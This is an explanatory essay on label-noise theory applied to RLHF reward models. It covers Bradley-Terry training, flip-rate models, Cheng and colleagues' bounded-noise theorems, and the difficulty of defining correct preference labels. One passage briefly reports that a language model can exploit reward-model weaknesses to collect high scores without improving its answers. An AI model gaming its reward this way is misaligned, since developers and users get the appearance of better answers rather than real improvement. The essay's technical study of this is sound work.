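# Whether guarantees for bounded, instance-dependent label noise carry over to reward models trained on human preference comparisons

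## Reward models, preference labels and label noise

Developers of language models steer them partly with reward models. A reward model is a program, usually adapted from a language model, that scores responses to prompts. It is trained on comparisons in which people read two responses and choose the one they think is better, and they sometimes choose wrongly. Researchers who study label noise have proved that a classifier can converge to the best possible one even when some training labels are wrong and the error rate varies from example to example, provided the rates satisfy certain bounds. The question is whether such a guarantee also covers reward models trained on human preferences.

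A comparison from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of human feedback on language models, shows how a wrong label could arise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use it as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct. A rater who had last followed South African politics before 2018, when Zuma left office, could easily have preferred the other answer, and so could one who likes short answers without hedging.

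### From comparisons to scores

In a comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which they preferred. A neural network fitted to their answers supplied the reward that the robots and agents learned to maximise.

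Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in the same way. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36, and the researchers trained a reward model on all of them. Contractors who labelled this training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If a comparison has a right answer, one of the two contractors must be wrong whenever they disagree.

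The scores then steer the language model through reinforcement learning. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The first term is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that a language model that drifts too far can collect high scores by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, without improving its answers. Errors in the labels affect the scores, and through them the language model's behaviour.

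Training recipes have grown longer since InstructGPT. For example, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 ran most of their reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then used preference reward models in a final stage to refine the model's general behavior. Human comparisons still matter most where no automatic check exists, and rater mistakes are also hardest to catch there.

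To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how choices depend on scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as a's lead grows. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a model in which the rater perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. The formula depends only on the difference in scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability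 unchanged. A comparison's reward margin is the difference between the true scores of its two responses.

Training consists of finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the rater picked that answer and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the rater picked the Zuma answer.

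When the reward model already favours the correct response, a wrong label also produces a larger correction than a correct one. Each training step changes the score difference in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. At a score difference of 1, that factor is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the wrong one, so the wrong label has nearly three times the effect. At a score difference of 4, it has more than fifty times the effect. A mislabelled comparison therefore changes the reward model most when the model already strongly favours the correct response.

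### Comparisons as a classification problem

Label noise theory concerns classifiers, so its terms must be adapted to comparisons. Let x be a comparison, made up of a prompt, a first response and a second response. The label is +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is. The clean posterior, η(x), is the probability that the label is +1 before any rater error. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for the true scores, η(x) is σ of the reward margin. The Bayes-optimal label is the more probable one under η, which is +1 when η(x) is above one half and −1 when it is below. No classifier can outperform one that always predicts the Bayes-optimal label.

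A clean posterior need not be 0 or 1. If η is 0.6, then 40% of error-free labels are −1, and none of those counts as label noise. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, reserve the word "noise" for external uncertainty that enters during labelling. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, apply the same distinction to preference data. They assume that the rater's true intention first generates a label according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that something such as distraction or tampering may then flip it.

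Each comparison x has two flip rates. The first, ρ₊(x), is the probability that a clean +1 is recorded as −1, and the second, ρ₋(x), is the probability that a clean −1 is recorded as +1. The noisy posterior, η̃(x), is the probability that the recorded label is +1. Someone with a preference dataset can try to estimate η̃, but they want to know η, the probability that the clean label is +1.

Ideally one would train a classifier by minimising the share of examples it gets wrong. That share is neither smooth nor convex in the classifier's parameters, and minimising it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2020) explains that people therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for it. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if the function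 that minimises its average value always has the sign of the Bayes-optimal label. The paper's theorem is the one at issue for reward models.

If f(x) is the score of the first response minus the score of the second, and y is the label, then the reward model's loss is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). This is the ordinary logistic loss, which is classification-calibrated. In this sense, a reward model is a classifier of comparisons, and its prediction is the sign of f(x).

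A learning method is consistent if, as the number of training examples grows without limit, the error rate of the classifier it produces converges to that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Noisy labels make this harder to achieve because the training labels follow η̃, while the error rate is measured against clean labels, which follow η. A reward model could keep getting better at predicting what raters click without its error rate on clean labels converging to the Bayes-optimal rate.

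### Four models of label noise

Whether consistency is achievable depends on what the flip rates are allowed to vary with. There are four standard assumptions about this, ranging from the most restrictive to the most general.

The simplest model of label noise uses one constant rate for every example. Christiano and colleagues' original method assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which is a flip rate of 5% because a random answer is right half the time. They reasoned that people have some constant chance of making a mistake, however large the difference in reward. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, raters reject a response whose reward is higher by 4 only 1.8% of the time; the adjustment raises this to 6.6%. It also lowers the training loss from a wrong label at that difference from 4.0 to 2.7, and caps it at about 3.0 for any difference. *Models of human preference for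 learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the 10% figure has no stated basis, and fits the constant to the data instead.

With one rate per class, the flip rate depends only on the correct label. The label records whether the first or second response is better, so a natural example is a hurried rater who tends to click on the first. Such a rater might err 5% of the time when the first response is better and 20% of the time when the second is, whatever the two responses contain. Not every pool of raters favours the first response. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed how annotators read the responses they were judging, and a statistical test found no bias towards either position.

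With a per-instance noise rate, the chance of a flip depends on the comparison but not on the label. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two pairs of responses. In the first, the user asks to reschedule something to 10 AM; one response complies and the other changes the time to 2 PM. Raters rarely choose wrongly here. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance, and raters split. Pan and colleagues assume that the practical response is truly preferred and count votes for the empathetic one as noise, though these votes could equally be called legitimate preferences, depending on what the correct label is meant to record. Xu and colleagues use this kind of noise model for preference pairs, predicting each comparison's flip rate from features such as the responses' average length, the gap in length and the estimated reward margin,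 all of which stay the same if the two responses swap places.

The most general noise model lets the error rate depend on both the instance and its true label. Suppose a rater who is impressed by length compares a short, accurate response with a long, padded one. The rater will seldom choose wrongly if the long response is better, but often will if the short one is. The error rate therefore varies between comparisons, because the lengths differ, and also depends on which response is better. The strength of this effect in practice is hard to establish because length and quality go together. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gives the example of legal work, where an answer may be long because it covers edge cases and nuances that a good answer must include. Cheng and colleagues use the most general model and add only upper bounds on the error rates.

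### How the noisy posterior depends on the clean one

One formula covers all four models. A recorded +1 can come about in two ways. Either the clean label was +1, with probability η, and it survived, with probability 1 − ρ₊; or the clean label was −1, with probability 1 − η, and it flipped, with probability ρ₋. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

η̃ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η).

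Every quantity in the formula may vary with x. Menon and colleagues prove the formula for instance- and label-dependent noise, and the simpler models follow by restricting the rates. When the two rates are equal, the formula becomes η̃ = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η), the version that Xu and colleagues use. Fixing ρ at 0.05 gives the adjustment that Christiano and colleagues use, η̃ = 0.9η + 0.05.

Return to the short response and the padded one, and put the short one first. Suppose that 80 of 100 error-free labels would favour it, so η = 0.8. Suppose too that the rater's weakness for length flips 30% of those labels (ρ₊ = 0.3) and that 10% of the labels favouring the padded response flip the other way (ρ₋ = 0.1). Of the 80, 56 survive. Of the remaining 20, 2 flip into the first group. The dataset shows 58 votes out of 100 for the short response:

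η̃ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58.

The short response still gets most of the recorded votes, so the more common recorded label is also the Bayes-optimal one. But a clear preference now looks like a near tie, and the recorded votes alone are not enough to tell this comparison from an error-free one with a clean posterior of 0.58.

Anyone who knew both flip rates could undo the damage by solving for η:

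η = (η̃ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

The division works only if the rates do not sum to 1. When they do, the formula reduces to η̃ = ρ₋, and the recorded labels carry no information about which response is better. Cheng and colleagues require, as part of their bounded-noise condition, that the sum stay below 1 for every example.

A single constant flip rate ρ does not fit human raters, because a person's chance of misjudging a comparison depends on its content. Almost anyone can spot a wrong meeting time, but few can check a long legal argument. Agreement rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark on rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, human choices matched an automated judge about half the time when the judge's scores were within two points of each other, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten apart. *Deep Research,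 Shallow Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that human annotators agree less when the systems they compare are close in quality. But under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement would fall on such comparisons even if nobody made a mistake, because the clean posterior is already near one half. Only disagreement beyond what the clean posterior implies is a sign of higher flip rates.

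## What the bounded-noise theorem assumes and proves

Cheng and colleagues allow flip rates to vary from example to example, as human error rates do, as long as the rates stay within certain bounds. Their guarantee rests on two theorems. Theorem 1, which does not involve flip rates, shows that a classifier trained on examples with the right labels converges to the Bayes-optimal classifier. Theorem 2 uses the bounds on the flip rates to find such examples in a noisy dataset. Neither theorem shows that ordinary training on the noisy labels converges to the Bayes-optimal classifier, and under these bounds it sometimes does not.

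### The bounded-noise condition

For every example x, the condition requires

0 ≤ ρ₊(x) ≤ ρ₊max < 1,

0 ≤ ρ₋(x) ≤ ρ₋max < 1,

ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1.

The caps ρ₊max and ρ₋max are constants for the whole dataset, while the last line applies to each example separately. Both caps could be 0.9, as long as the two rates for each example sum to less than 1. Cheng and colleagues interpret the last line as a requirement that clean and recorded labels agree on average. A clean +1 is recorded correctly with probability 1 − ρ₊ and a clean −1 with probability 1 − ρ₋, and the average of these two probabilities must exceed one half.

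The better-known Massart condition is much stricter than the bounded-noise condition. It caps every flip rate at one constant below one half. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, it also assumes that the two classes do not overlap, so each example has only one possible clean label. Unlike the bounded-noise condition, these assumptions guarantee that the recorded label is right more than half the time on every example, and that a majority vote of enough independent raters would almost always be right.

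To see why, take the short, accurate response and the long, padded one again, with the short one first, and make the raters' weakness for length stronger. Suppose that 70 of 100 error-free labels would favour the short response (η = 0.7), that 60% of those flip (ρ₊ = 0.6), and that 10% of the labels favouring the padded response flip the other way (ρ₋ = 0.1). The rates sum to 0.7, so the condition holds. Of the 70 labels, 28 survive, and 3 of the other 30 join them:

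η̃ = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.31.

Only 45 of the 100 labels flipped, but 69 of the recorded labels now favour the padded response. Most recorded labels therefore differ from the Bayes-optimal label, and more votes from the same raters would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Rearranging the formula for the noisy posterior shows where the reversal comes from:

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)(η − 1/2) + (ρ₋ − ρ₊)/2.

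The product on the right shrinks the clean preference towards a tie but cannot reverse it, because the rates sum to less than 1. The remaining term moves the votes towards whichever response the errors favour. In the example, the product is 0.06 and the remaining term is −0.25, which gives −0.19, so η̃ = 0.31. When the two rates are equal, the remaining term vanishes and the recorded majority is always right. Menon and colleagues proved that, in this case, any method consistent for the recorded labels is also consistent for the clean labels. Cheng and colleagues also wanted a guarantee for unequal rates, where they could not rely directly on the recorded labels.

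### Theorem 1: training on distilled examples

A distilled example is one whose label is Bayes-optimal. This label can differ from one that a careful rater assigns without error. If η = 0.7, the distilled label is always +1, although 30% of error-free labels are −1.

By Theorem 1, the clean data and a set of distilled examples have the same Bayes-optimal classifier if they have the same support, meaning that the same inputs can occur in both. In the distilled data, every comparison with η above one half has the label +1, and every comparison with η below one half has the label −1. These are by definition the Bayes-optimal labels, and the best classifier for the distilled data reproduces them. The supports must match because the distilled data determine the best prediction only for inputs that can occur in them.

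Real training sets are finite, so Cheng and colleagues add a bound on how far training can fall short. Given m independent distilled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 2R + 2b√(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

The excess loss is the trained classifier's average surrogate loss on distilled data minus the lowest average that any function in the chosen class achieves. The constant b is the largest value the loss can take. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the function class can fit random signs and is larger for more flexible classes. With score differences capped at 4 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term contributes about 0.10 for 10,000 distilled comparisons and about 0.01 for a million. For the bound to become small, R must also shrink, which is not guaranteed for a large neural network.

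A low surrogate loss leads to correct labels only if the loss is classification-calibrated and the function class is rich enough to contain the best function. A reward model's logistic loss is classification-calibrated, but it also needs the cap on score differences. Without the cap, the loss would have no upper bound b. No finite score would minimise it either, because distilled labels never vary for a given comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows.

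The richness assumption is less certain to hold. A reward model represents preferences only as differences between scores, so it cannot represent circular ones. If most error-free labels favour response A over B, B over C and C over A, no scores can get all three comparisons right, however much distilled data is added.

### Theorem 2: using the bounds to find distilled examples

Nobody can look up which examples in a noisy dataset are distilled. Theorem 2 gives a rule for finding some of them from the noisy posterior and the two caps:

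- if η̃(x) > (1 + ρ₋max)/2, label the example +1;
- if η̃(x) < (1 − ρ₊max)/2, label it −1;
- otherwise, leave it out.

The rule replaces the recorded label, so if η̃ is 0.9, the example enters the new dataset as +1 even if the one rater who saw the comparison chose the second response.

The proof takes a few lines. Write the noisy posterior as η̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋ and suppose that η ≤ 1/2. The bracket is positive, because the rates sum to less than 1, so

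η̃ ≤ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 + ρ₋ = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2 ≤ (1 + ρ₋max)/2.

If η̃ is above the last quantity, then η must be above 1/2, and +1 is the Bayes-optimal label. In the same way, if η ≥ 1/2, then

η̃ ≥ (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2 ≥ (1 − ρ₊max)/2,

so a smaller η̃ means that −1 is the Bayes-optimal label.

The comparison with η̃ = 0.31 has flip rates of 0.6 and 0.1. If the caps equal those rates, the cutoffs are 0.2 for −1 and 0.55 for +1. The noisy posterior falls between them, so the method leaves the comparison out, whereas ordinary training would have taught the classifier to prefer the padded response. Someone who knew this comparison's own flip rates could still correctly label it +1, because 0.31 is above the dividing line given by the middle quantity in the proof, (1 − 0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25.

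For preference data, the two caps will usually be the same. Swapping the responses turns a clean +1 into a clean −1, and if raters ignore the order of the responses, it also swaps the two flip rates. If a preference for longer responses flips 60% of labels when the short response comes first, it will also flip 60% when the short response comes second. In a dataset with both orders, each cap must therefore be at least 0.6. With both caps at 0.6, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.8.

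Such cutoffs discard a lot of data. With both caps at 0.5, a comparison qualifies only if its noisy posterior is below 0.25 or above 0.75. Even when every error-free label would favour the first response, the noisy posterior is 1 − ρ₊, so the comparison qualifies only if raters err on it less than a quarter of the time. When raters make no errors, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the two responses' rewards must differ by more than about 1.1.

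An exact tie (η = 1/2) is never collected, whatever its flip rates, because its noisy posterior equals (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which always lies between the cutoffs or on one of them. The closest comparisons are therefore the hardest to collect. Under boundary-consistent noise, where flip rates are highest near η = 1/2, they also most need better labels.

### Making the method consistent

Cheng and colleagues build their learning method, Algorithm 1, around this rule. It has four steps:

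1. Fit a probabilistic classifier to the recorded labels, to estimate η̃ for every example.
2. Collect the examples whose estimates lie beyond a cutoff, and give them the labels that the rule assigns.
3. Choose some of the remaining examples at random and ask human experts to label them.
4. Weight the resulting examples so that they resemble the full dataset, and train the final classifier on them.

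Theorem 2 is about the true noisy posterior, but step 1 only estimates it. If the estimate is too extreme, an example can cross a cutoff and be collected with the wrong label. Cheng and colleagues plot one trial on artificial data in which most but not all of the collected examples have correct labels. Preference datasets often have a single vote per comparison, in which case the estimate has to come almost entirely from similar comparisons.

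Step 3 is needed because the collected examples alone cannot satisfy Theorem 1. They exclude every input whose noisy posterior lies between the cutoffs, so their support is smaller than that of the full data. Two classifiers that agree on all the collected examples but disagree in this gap have the same loss on those examples, however many there are, so training does not favor the correct one. The gap always contains η = 1/2, so the missing region surrounds the boundary that the classifier is supposed to find.

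Random queries repair the support because they give every example in the gap a chance of entering the training set. The number of queries has to grow with the dataset, though. If a developer buys 20 expert labels and then keeps gathering comparisons, the classifier still learns about the gap only from those 20. Querying a fixed share of the gap avoids this problem, but the cost rises with the size of the dataset.

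Cheng and colleagues assume that experts give the distilled, or Bayes-optimal, label. This assumption, which they call reasonable, is stronger than it looks, because even an expert who never errs will not always give that label. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020) point out in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* that an example's recorded, clean and Bayes-optimal labels may all differ. The algorithm requests each example's clean label in an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper and the distilled label in the 2020 version.

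The convergence result still holds in this case. If the experts' labels follow η, then +1 is the more common answer exactly where +1 is the Bayes-optimal label, so the best classifier for the combined data is unchanged. However, close comparisons need more expert labels. The method fails if the experts share the raters' weaknesses. If they too choose the padded response 69% of the time in the example above, step 3 adds the errors that step 2 kept out.

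### Reweighting the examples

After step 3 the training set still has the wrong proportions. Suppose that 30% of all comparisons lie in the gap, but that expert labels make up only 1% of the distilled set. The classifier would then pay little attention to the gap. The remedy is to multiply each example's loss by

β(x) = P_D(x)/P_D*(x),

the probability of the input in the full data divided by its probability in the distilled set. In this example each expert-labelled comparison gets an average weight of 30, and each automatically collected one an average of about 0.7.

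The two probabilities are hard to estimate for complicated inputs. Cheng and colleagues use kernel mean matching, which finds the weights without estimating either. A kernel is a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. The method chooses the weights β₁, …, βₘ that minimise

½ βᵀKβ − κᵀβ,

where K holds the similarities between pairs of distilled examples, and κ measures how similar each distilled example is to the full dataset. The κ term raises the weight of an example that resembles many inputs in the full dataset. The K term lowers it if the distilled set already contains many like it. Two constraints keep each weight between 0 and a fixed maximum, and the average weight near 1. The table K has m² entries, which comes to ten billion for 100,000 comparisons, and Cheng and colleagues concede that the computing time may be a concern.

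Reweighting also brings in a further assumption, called Assumption 2: the clean data and the distilled data differ only in the distribution of inputs. In other words, the probability of each label given the input must be the same in both. But a distilled label is always the Bayes-optimal one, so its probability given the input is 0 or 1. Assumption 2 can hold exactly only if clean labels are deterministic too. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, make the same distinction: Bayes-optimal labels are deterministic, whereas clean labels are random draws from the clean posterior. (They also reuse Theorem 2's rule, to collect training data for a network that estimates flip rates.)

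Under the Bradley-Terry model, Assumption 2 fails on every comparison. The clean posterior never reaches 0 or 1, so clean labels sometimes favour the worse response, but distilled labels never do.

The damage is limited because Cheng and colleagues use the assumption for only one result, a bound on the classifier's excess surrogate loss on clean data. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in some cases, but say that the method is consistent either way, with or without reweighting. They kept reweighting because it usually improved accuracy in practice. For a reward model, the guarantee about which response scores higher still holds, but the bound on the logistic loss against clean labels, which also depends on the size of the score differences, no longer applies.

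### When the caps are unknown

So far the method has taken ρ₊max and ρ₋max as given. Cheng and colleagues admit that this seldom holds in practice, and estimating a separate flip rate for each example is no easier: *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) describes it as generally difficult. The noisy posterior does supply some bounds of its own. Since η̃ − ρ₋ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η, which cannot be negative,

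ρ₋(x) ≤ η̃(x), and likewise ρ₊(x) ≤ 1 − η̃(x).

These caps can't be used directly in the collection rule. Substituting η̃ for ρ₋max gives the requirement η̃ > (1 + η̃)/2, which is impossible because η̃ would have to exceed 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore average η̃ and 1 − η̃ over an example's k nearest neighbours, the k examples with the most similar features, and use these averages as approximate caps.

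This substitute has no guarantee, because an average over neighbours can fall below the example's own flip rate. The paper, as printed, also substitutes the average of η̃ for the cap on ρ₊ and the average of 1 − η̃ for the cap on ρ₋, but the inequalities above would pair them the other way round.

The pairing matters in practice when η̃ is about the same for an example and all its neighbours, as it often will be if the estimate is smooth. With the printed pairing, the rule collects such an example as +1 when η̃ is above 2/3 and as −1 when it is below 1/3. With the pairing that the inequalities suggest, the rule would not collect the example at all.

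If the neighbours in the running example also have noisy posteriors of 0.31, the printed pairing estimates the cap on ρ₊ as 0.31, about half the true rate of 0.6. The cutoff for −1 then rises from 0.2 to 0.345, so the comparison enters the distilled set with the wrong label. The other pairing gives a cutoff of 0.155, which would keep the comparison out, but it would fail in the same way if the neighbours' noisy posteriors averaged 0.7. Where raters share a bias across a group of similar comparisons, the neighbours' votes have the same bias and so cannot reveal it.

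### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression, both to estimate η̃ and to train the final classifier, and averaged each result over 1,000 trials. One of their two real datasets was USPS, from which they took 1,100 handwritten sixes and 1,100 eights. The other was UCI Image, with 1,188 positive and 898 negative examples. They trained on three quarters of each dataset, tested on the rest and added the label noise themselves. In each trial they drew random weights w₊ and w₋ and set

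ρ₊(x) = ρ₊max · σ(w₊ · x) and ρ₋(x) = ρ₋max · σ(w₋ · x).

The noisiest setting had both caps at 0.5, which works out to an average flip rate of 25%. Cheng and colleagues allowed 20 queries for clean labels and obtained these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Training data | UCI Image | USPS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean labels | 83.10 | 98.07 |
| Noisy labels | 68.72 | 77.73 |
| Noisy labels, 20 of them replaced by queried labels | 69.19 | 78.06 |
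| Automatically collected examples only | 64.49 | 82.22 |
| Collected examples and 20 queried labels | 73.64 | 83.35 |
| The same, reweighted (the full method) | 75.64 | 83.19 |
| Full method with caps estimated from neighbours | 74.51 | 83.40 |

On USPS, automatic collection raises accuracy by 4.5 points over ordinary noisy training, the queried labels add about one more point, and reweighting makes no real difference. The full method is still nearly 15 points below training on clean labels.

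In the noisiest setting on UCI Image, automatic collection alone does worse than plain noisy training by 4.2 points. It does worse in four of the seven combinations of caps that Cheng and colleagues tried, and in all seven when they estimated the caps from neighbours. Adding 20 queried labels, little more than 1% of the original training data, to the collected examples raises accuracy by 9.2 points, while adding the same labels to the noisy dataset raises it by only half a point. I would expect this pattern if the collected examples leave a gap around the boundary, as the support argument predicts.

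Results on the artificial data, two overlapping clouds of points in a plane, support the same conclusion. With both caps at 0.49, automatic collection averaged 89.5%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across trials, so it must have failed badly in some trials. Three queried labels raised the average to 98.2% and cut the standard deviation to 2.6 points.

Plain noisy training is therefore worth keeping as a baseline, especially where nobody can supply trustworthy labels for the gap. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have since given it theoretical support in *Label Noise*, which measures how much of the clean posterior's signal remains in the noisy posterior for each example.

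The experiments are a mild test for preference data. The sigmoid is always below 1 and the caps were at most 0.5, so every flip rate stayed below one half, and no trial included a case like the comparison with ρ₊ = 0.6. The random weights made errors depend on an arbitrary direction in the features, so errors had no tendency to cluster where the correct label is in doubt. A handwritten six is rarely mistaken for an eight, so the clean labels in USPS are close to deterministic, while many pairs of responses would divide even raters who made no mistakes.

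## Deciding what counts as the correct label

Cheng and colleagues knew the correct labels in their experiments because they had added the noise themselves. A developer with a preference dataset has only the raters' choices, and people may disagree about what the correct label is. Every flip rate therefore depends on what the developer decides to count as correct.

In the earlier example from Pan and colleagues, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Suppose the practical response comes first and 60% of raters choose it.

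### Three definitions, three flip rates

The correct label could be the choice each rater would stand by after reading both responses carefully. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines label noise in this way, as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgement. If all the raters chose as they meant to, the clean posterior is 0.6 and the flip rate is zero. If each rater instead had a 5% chance of clicking on the wrong response, the clean posterior is (0.6 − 0.05)/0.9 ≈ 0.61, and most votes for empathy are still what the rater meant to choose.

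Annotators do not always have a considered judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator in the PRISM dataset who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator has no real opinion but responds because the task requires an answer.

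A developer can instead treat the majority judgement of a population as correct. The practical response is then always correct, and the 40% who chose empathy made errors. If the raters are a random sample of that population, the flip rate cannot exceed one half, because at most half of the population disagrees with the majority judgement. This limit is no longer guaranteed if the raters differ from the people whose judgement is supposed to count. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends choosing annotators who reflect the diversity of the target population.

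The remaining candidate is the judgement of an informed expert. If the expert prefers empathy here, 60% of the raters are wrong.

| Correct label | Clean posterior η | Flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each rater's considered judgement, with no slips | 0.6 | 0 |
| Majority judgement of the raters' population | 1 | ρ₊ = 0.4 |
| Expert who prefers the practical response | 1 | ρ₊ = 0.4 |
| Expert who prefers the empathetic response | 0 | ρ₋ = 0.6 |

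Most considered judgements favour the practical response, so individual and majority judgement give the same Bayes-optimal label here. But the choice between them changes how many votes count as errors, and therefore how strongly a reward model should favour that response. Using an expert's judgement instead can reverse the label.

The definition also affects how to score a reward model. For subjective judgements, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring predictions against one rater at a time and averaging, so a model that picks the practical response scores 0.6 on this comparison. Where an objective answer exists, agreement with raters can mislead. If 90% of the raters' labels match the truth, a perfect classifier agrees with 90% of the labels, but so does a classifier with 80% accuracy that repeats all the raters' mistakes and adds as many of its own.

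### Two readings of Bradley-Terry randomness

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward margin of about 0.41 gives a 60:40 split. The formula does not settle whether the 40% are mistakes.

On one reading, which Xu and colleagues adopt, the randomness is part of the clean posterior η. People who judge carefully still disagree, so η is 0.6, and any labeling errors are added afterwards.

On the other reading, the response with the higher true reward is always correct, and the randomness comes from the rater's error in perceiving the rewards. The clean posterior is then 1, and the flip rate is σ(−|reward margin|), which is 40% at a margin of 0.41 and falls as the margin grows. Menon and colleagues consider a similar model reasonable for human annotation, in which clean labels are deterministic and errors become rarer with distance from the boundary.

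The Bayes-optimal label is the same whether or not the randomness in preference labels is treated as error. But Cheng and colleagues' Assumption 2 requires clean labels to be deterministic, so it can hold only if the randomness is error.

Some variation fits neither reading. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, do not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or whose choices depend on the wording or the order of presentation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the assumption that the target is stable, and points out that datasets usually lack direct measures of a rater's state.

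### What recorded choices cannot reveal

More votes on the same comparison cannot show which reading is right, since both predict a 60:40 split. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example. A clean posterior of 1 with both flip rates at 0.3 produces a noisy posterior of 0.7, and so does a clean posterior of 0.7 with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ ≈ 0.233.

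A noisy posterior of 0.6 is compatible with any clean posterior η. If η is at least 0.6, the flip rates ρ₋ = 0 and ρ₊ = 1 − 0.6/η produce it. If η is below 0.6, ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = (0.6 − η)/(1 − η) produce it. For example, a clean posterior of 0.4, which reverses the Bayes-optimal label, needs only ρ₋ = 1/3. The two rates always sum to less than 1, so the part of the bounded-noise condition that requires this doesn't rule out any value of η.

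Only the caps on the noise rates can narrow down the possible correct labels. With both caps at 0.1, the upper cutoff in Theorem 2 is 0.55, so a noisy posterior of 0.6 is enough to label the comparison +1. With both caps at 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.65, and the same posterior leaves the comparison undecided. The caps must therefore be set using information about the raters that is not in these votes.

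The same problem affects reward margins. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a Bradley-Terry model in which the noise varies from prompt to prompt:

P(a preferred to b) = σ((r(a) − r(b))/q),

where q is the prompt's noise scale. Doubling both the reward difference and q leaves every choice probability unchanged. A close comparison with attentive raters can therefore produce the same votes as a hard-to-judge comparison with a large difference in quality.

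Collecting several votes per comparison helps only if all the votes are noisy versions of one hidden true label. Under that assumption, Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three independent, informative labels are necessary and sufficient to recover the flip rates. For example, if the first response is correct in 75% of a batch of similar comparisons and every vote has a 30% chance of flipping, the first response gets 60% of all votes, and three raters all agree on 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the comparisons. If every comparison were instead a genuine 60:40 split, the first response would get the same share of votes, but the three raters would all agree on only 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of the comparisons.

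A developer can thus use three votes to tell these two cases apart. But suppose nobody makes a mistake, and people split 70:30 on three quarters of the comparisons and 30:70 on the rest. The votes then have the same distribution as in the batch with errors. A developer who has decided that each comparison has one correct label can use repeated votes to measure flip rates, but cannot use them to establish that a single correct label exists.

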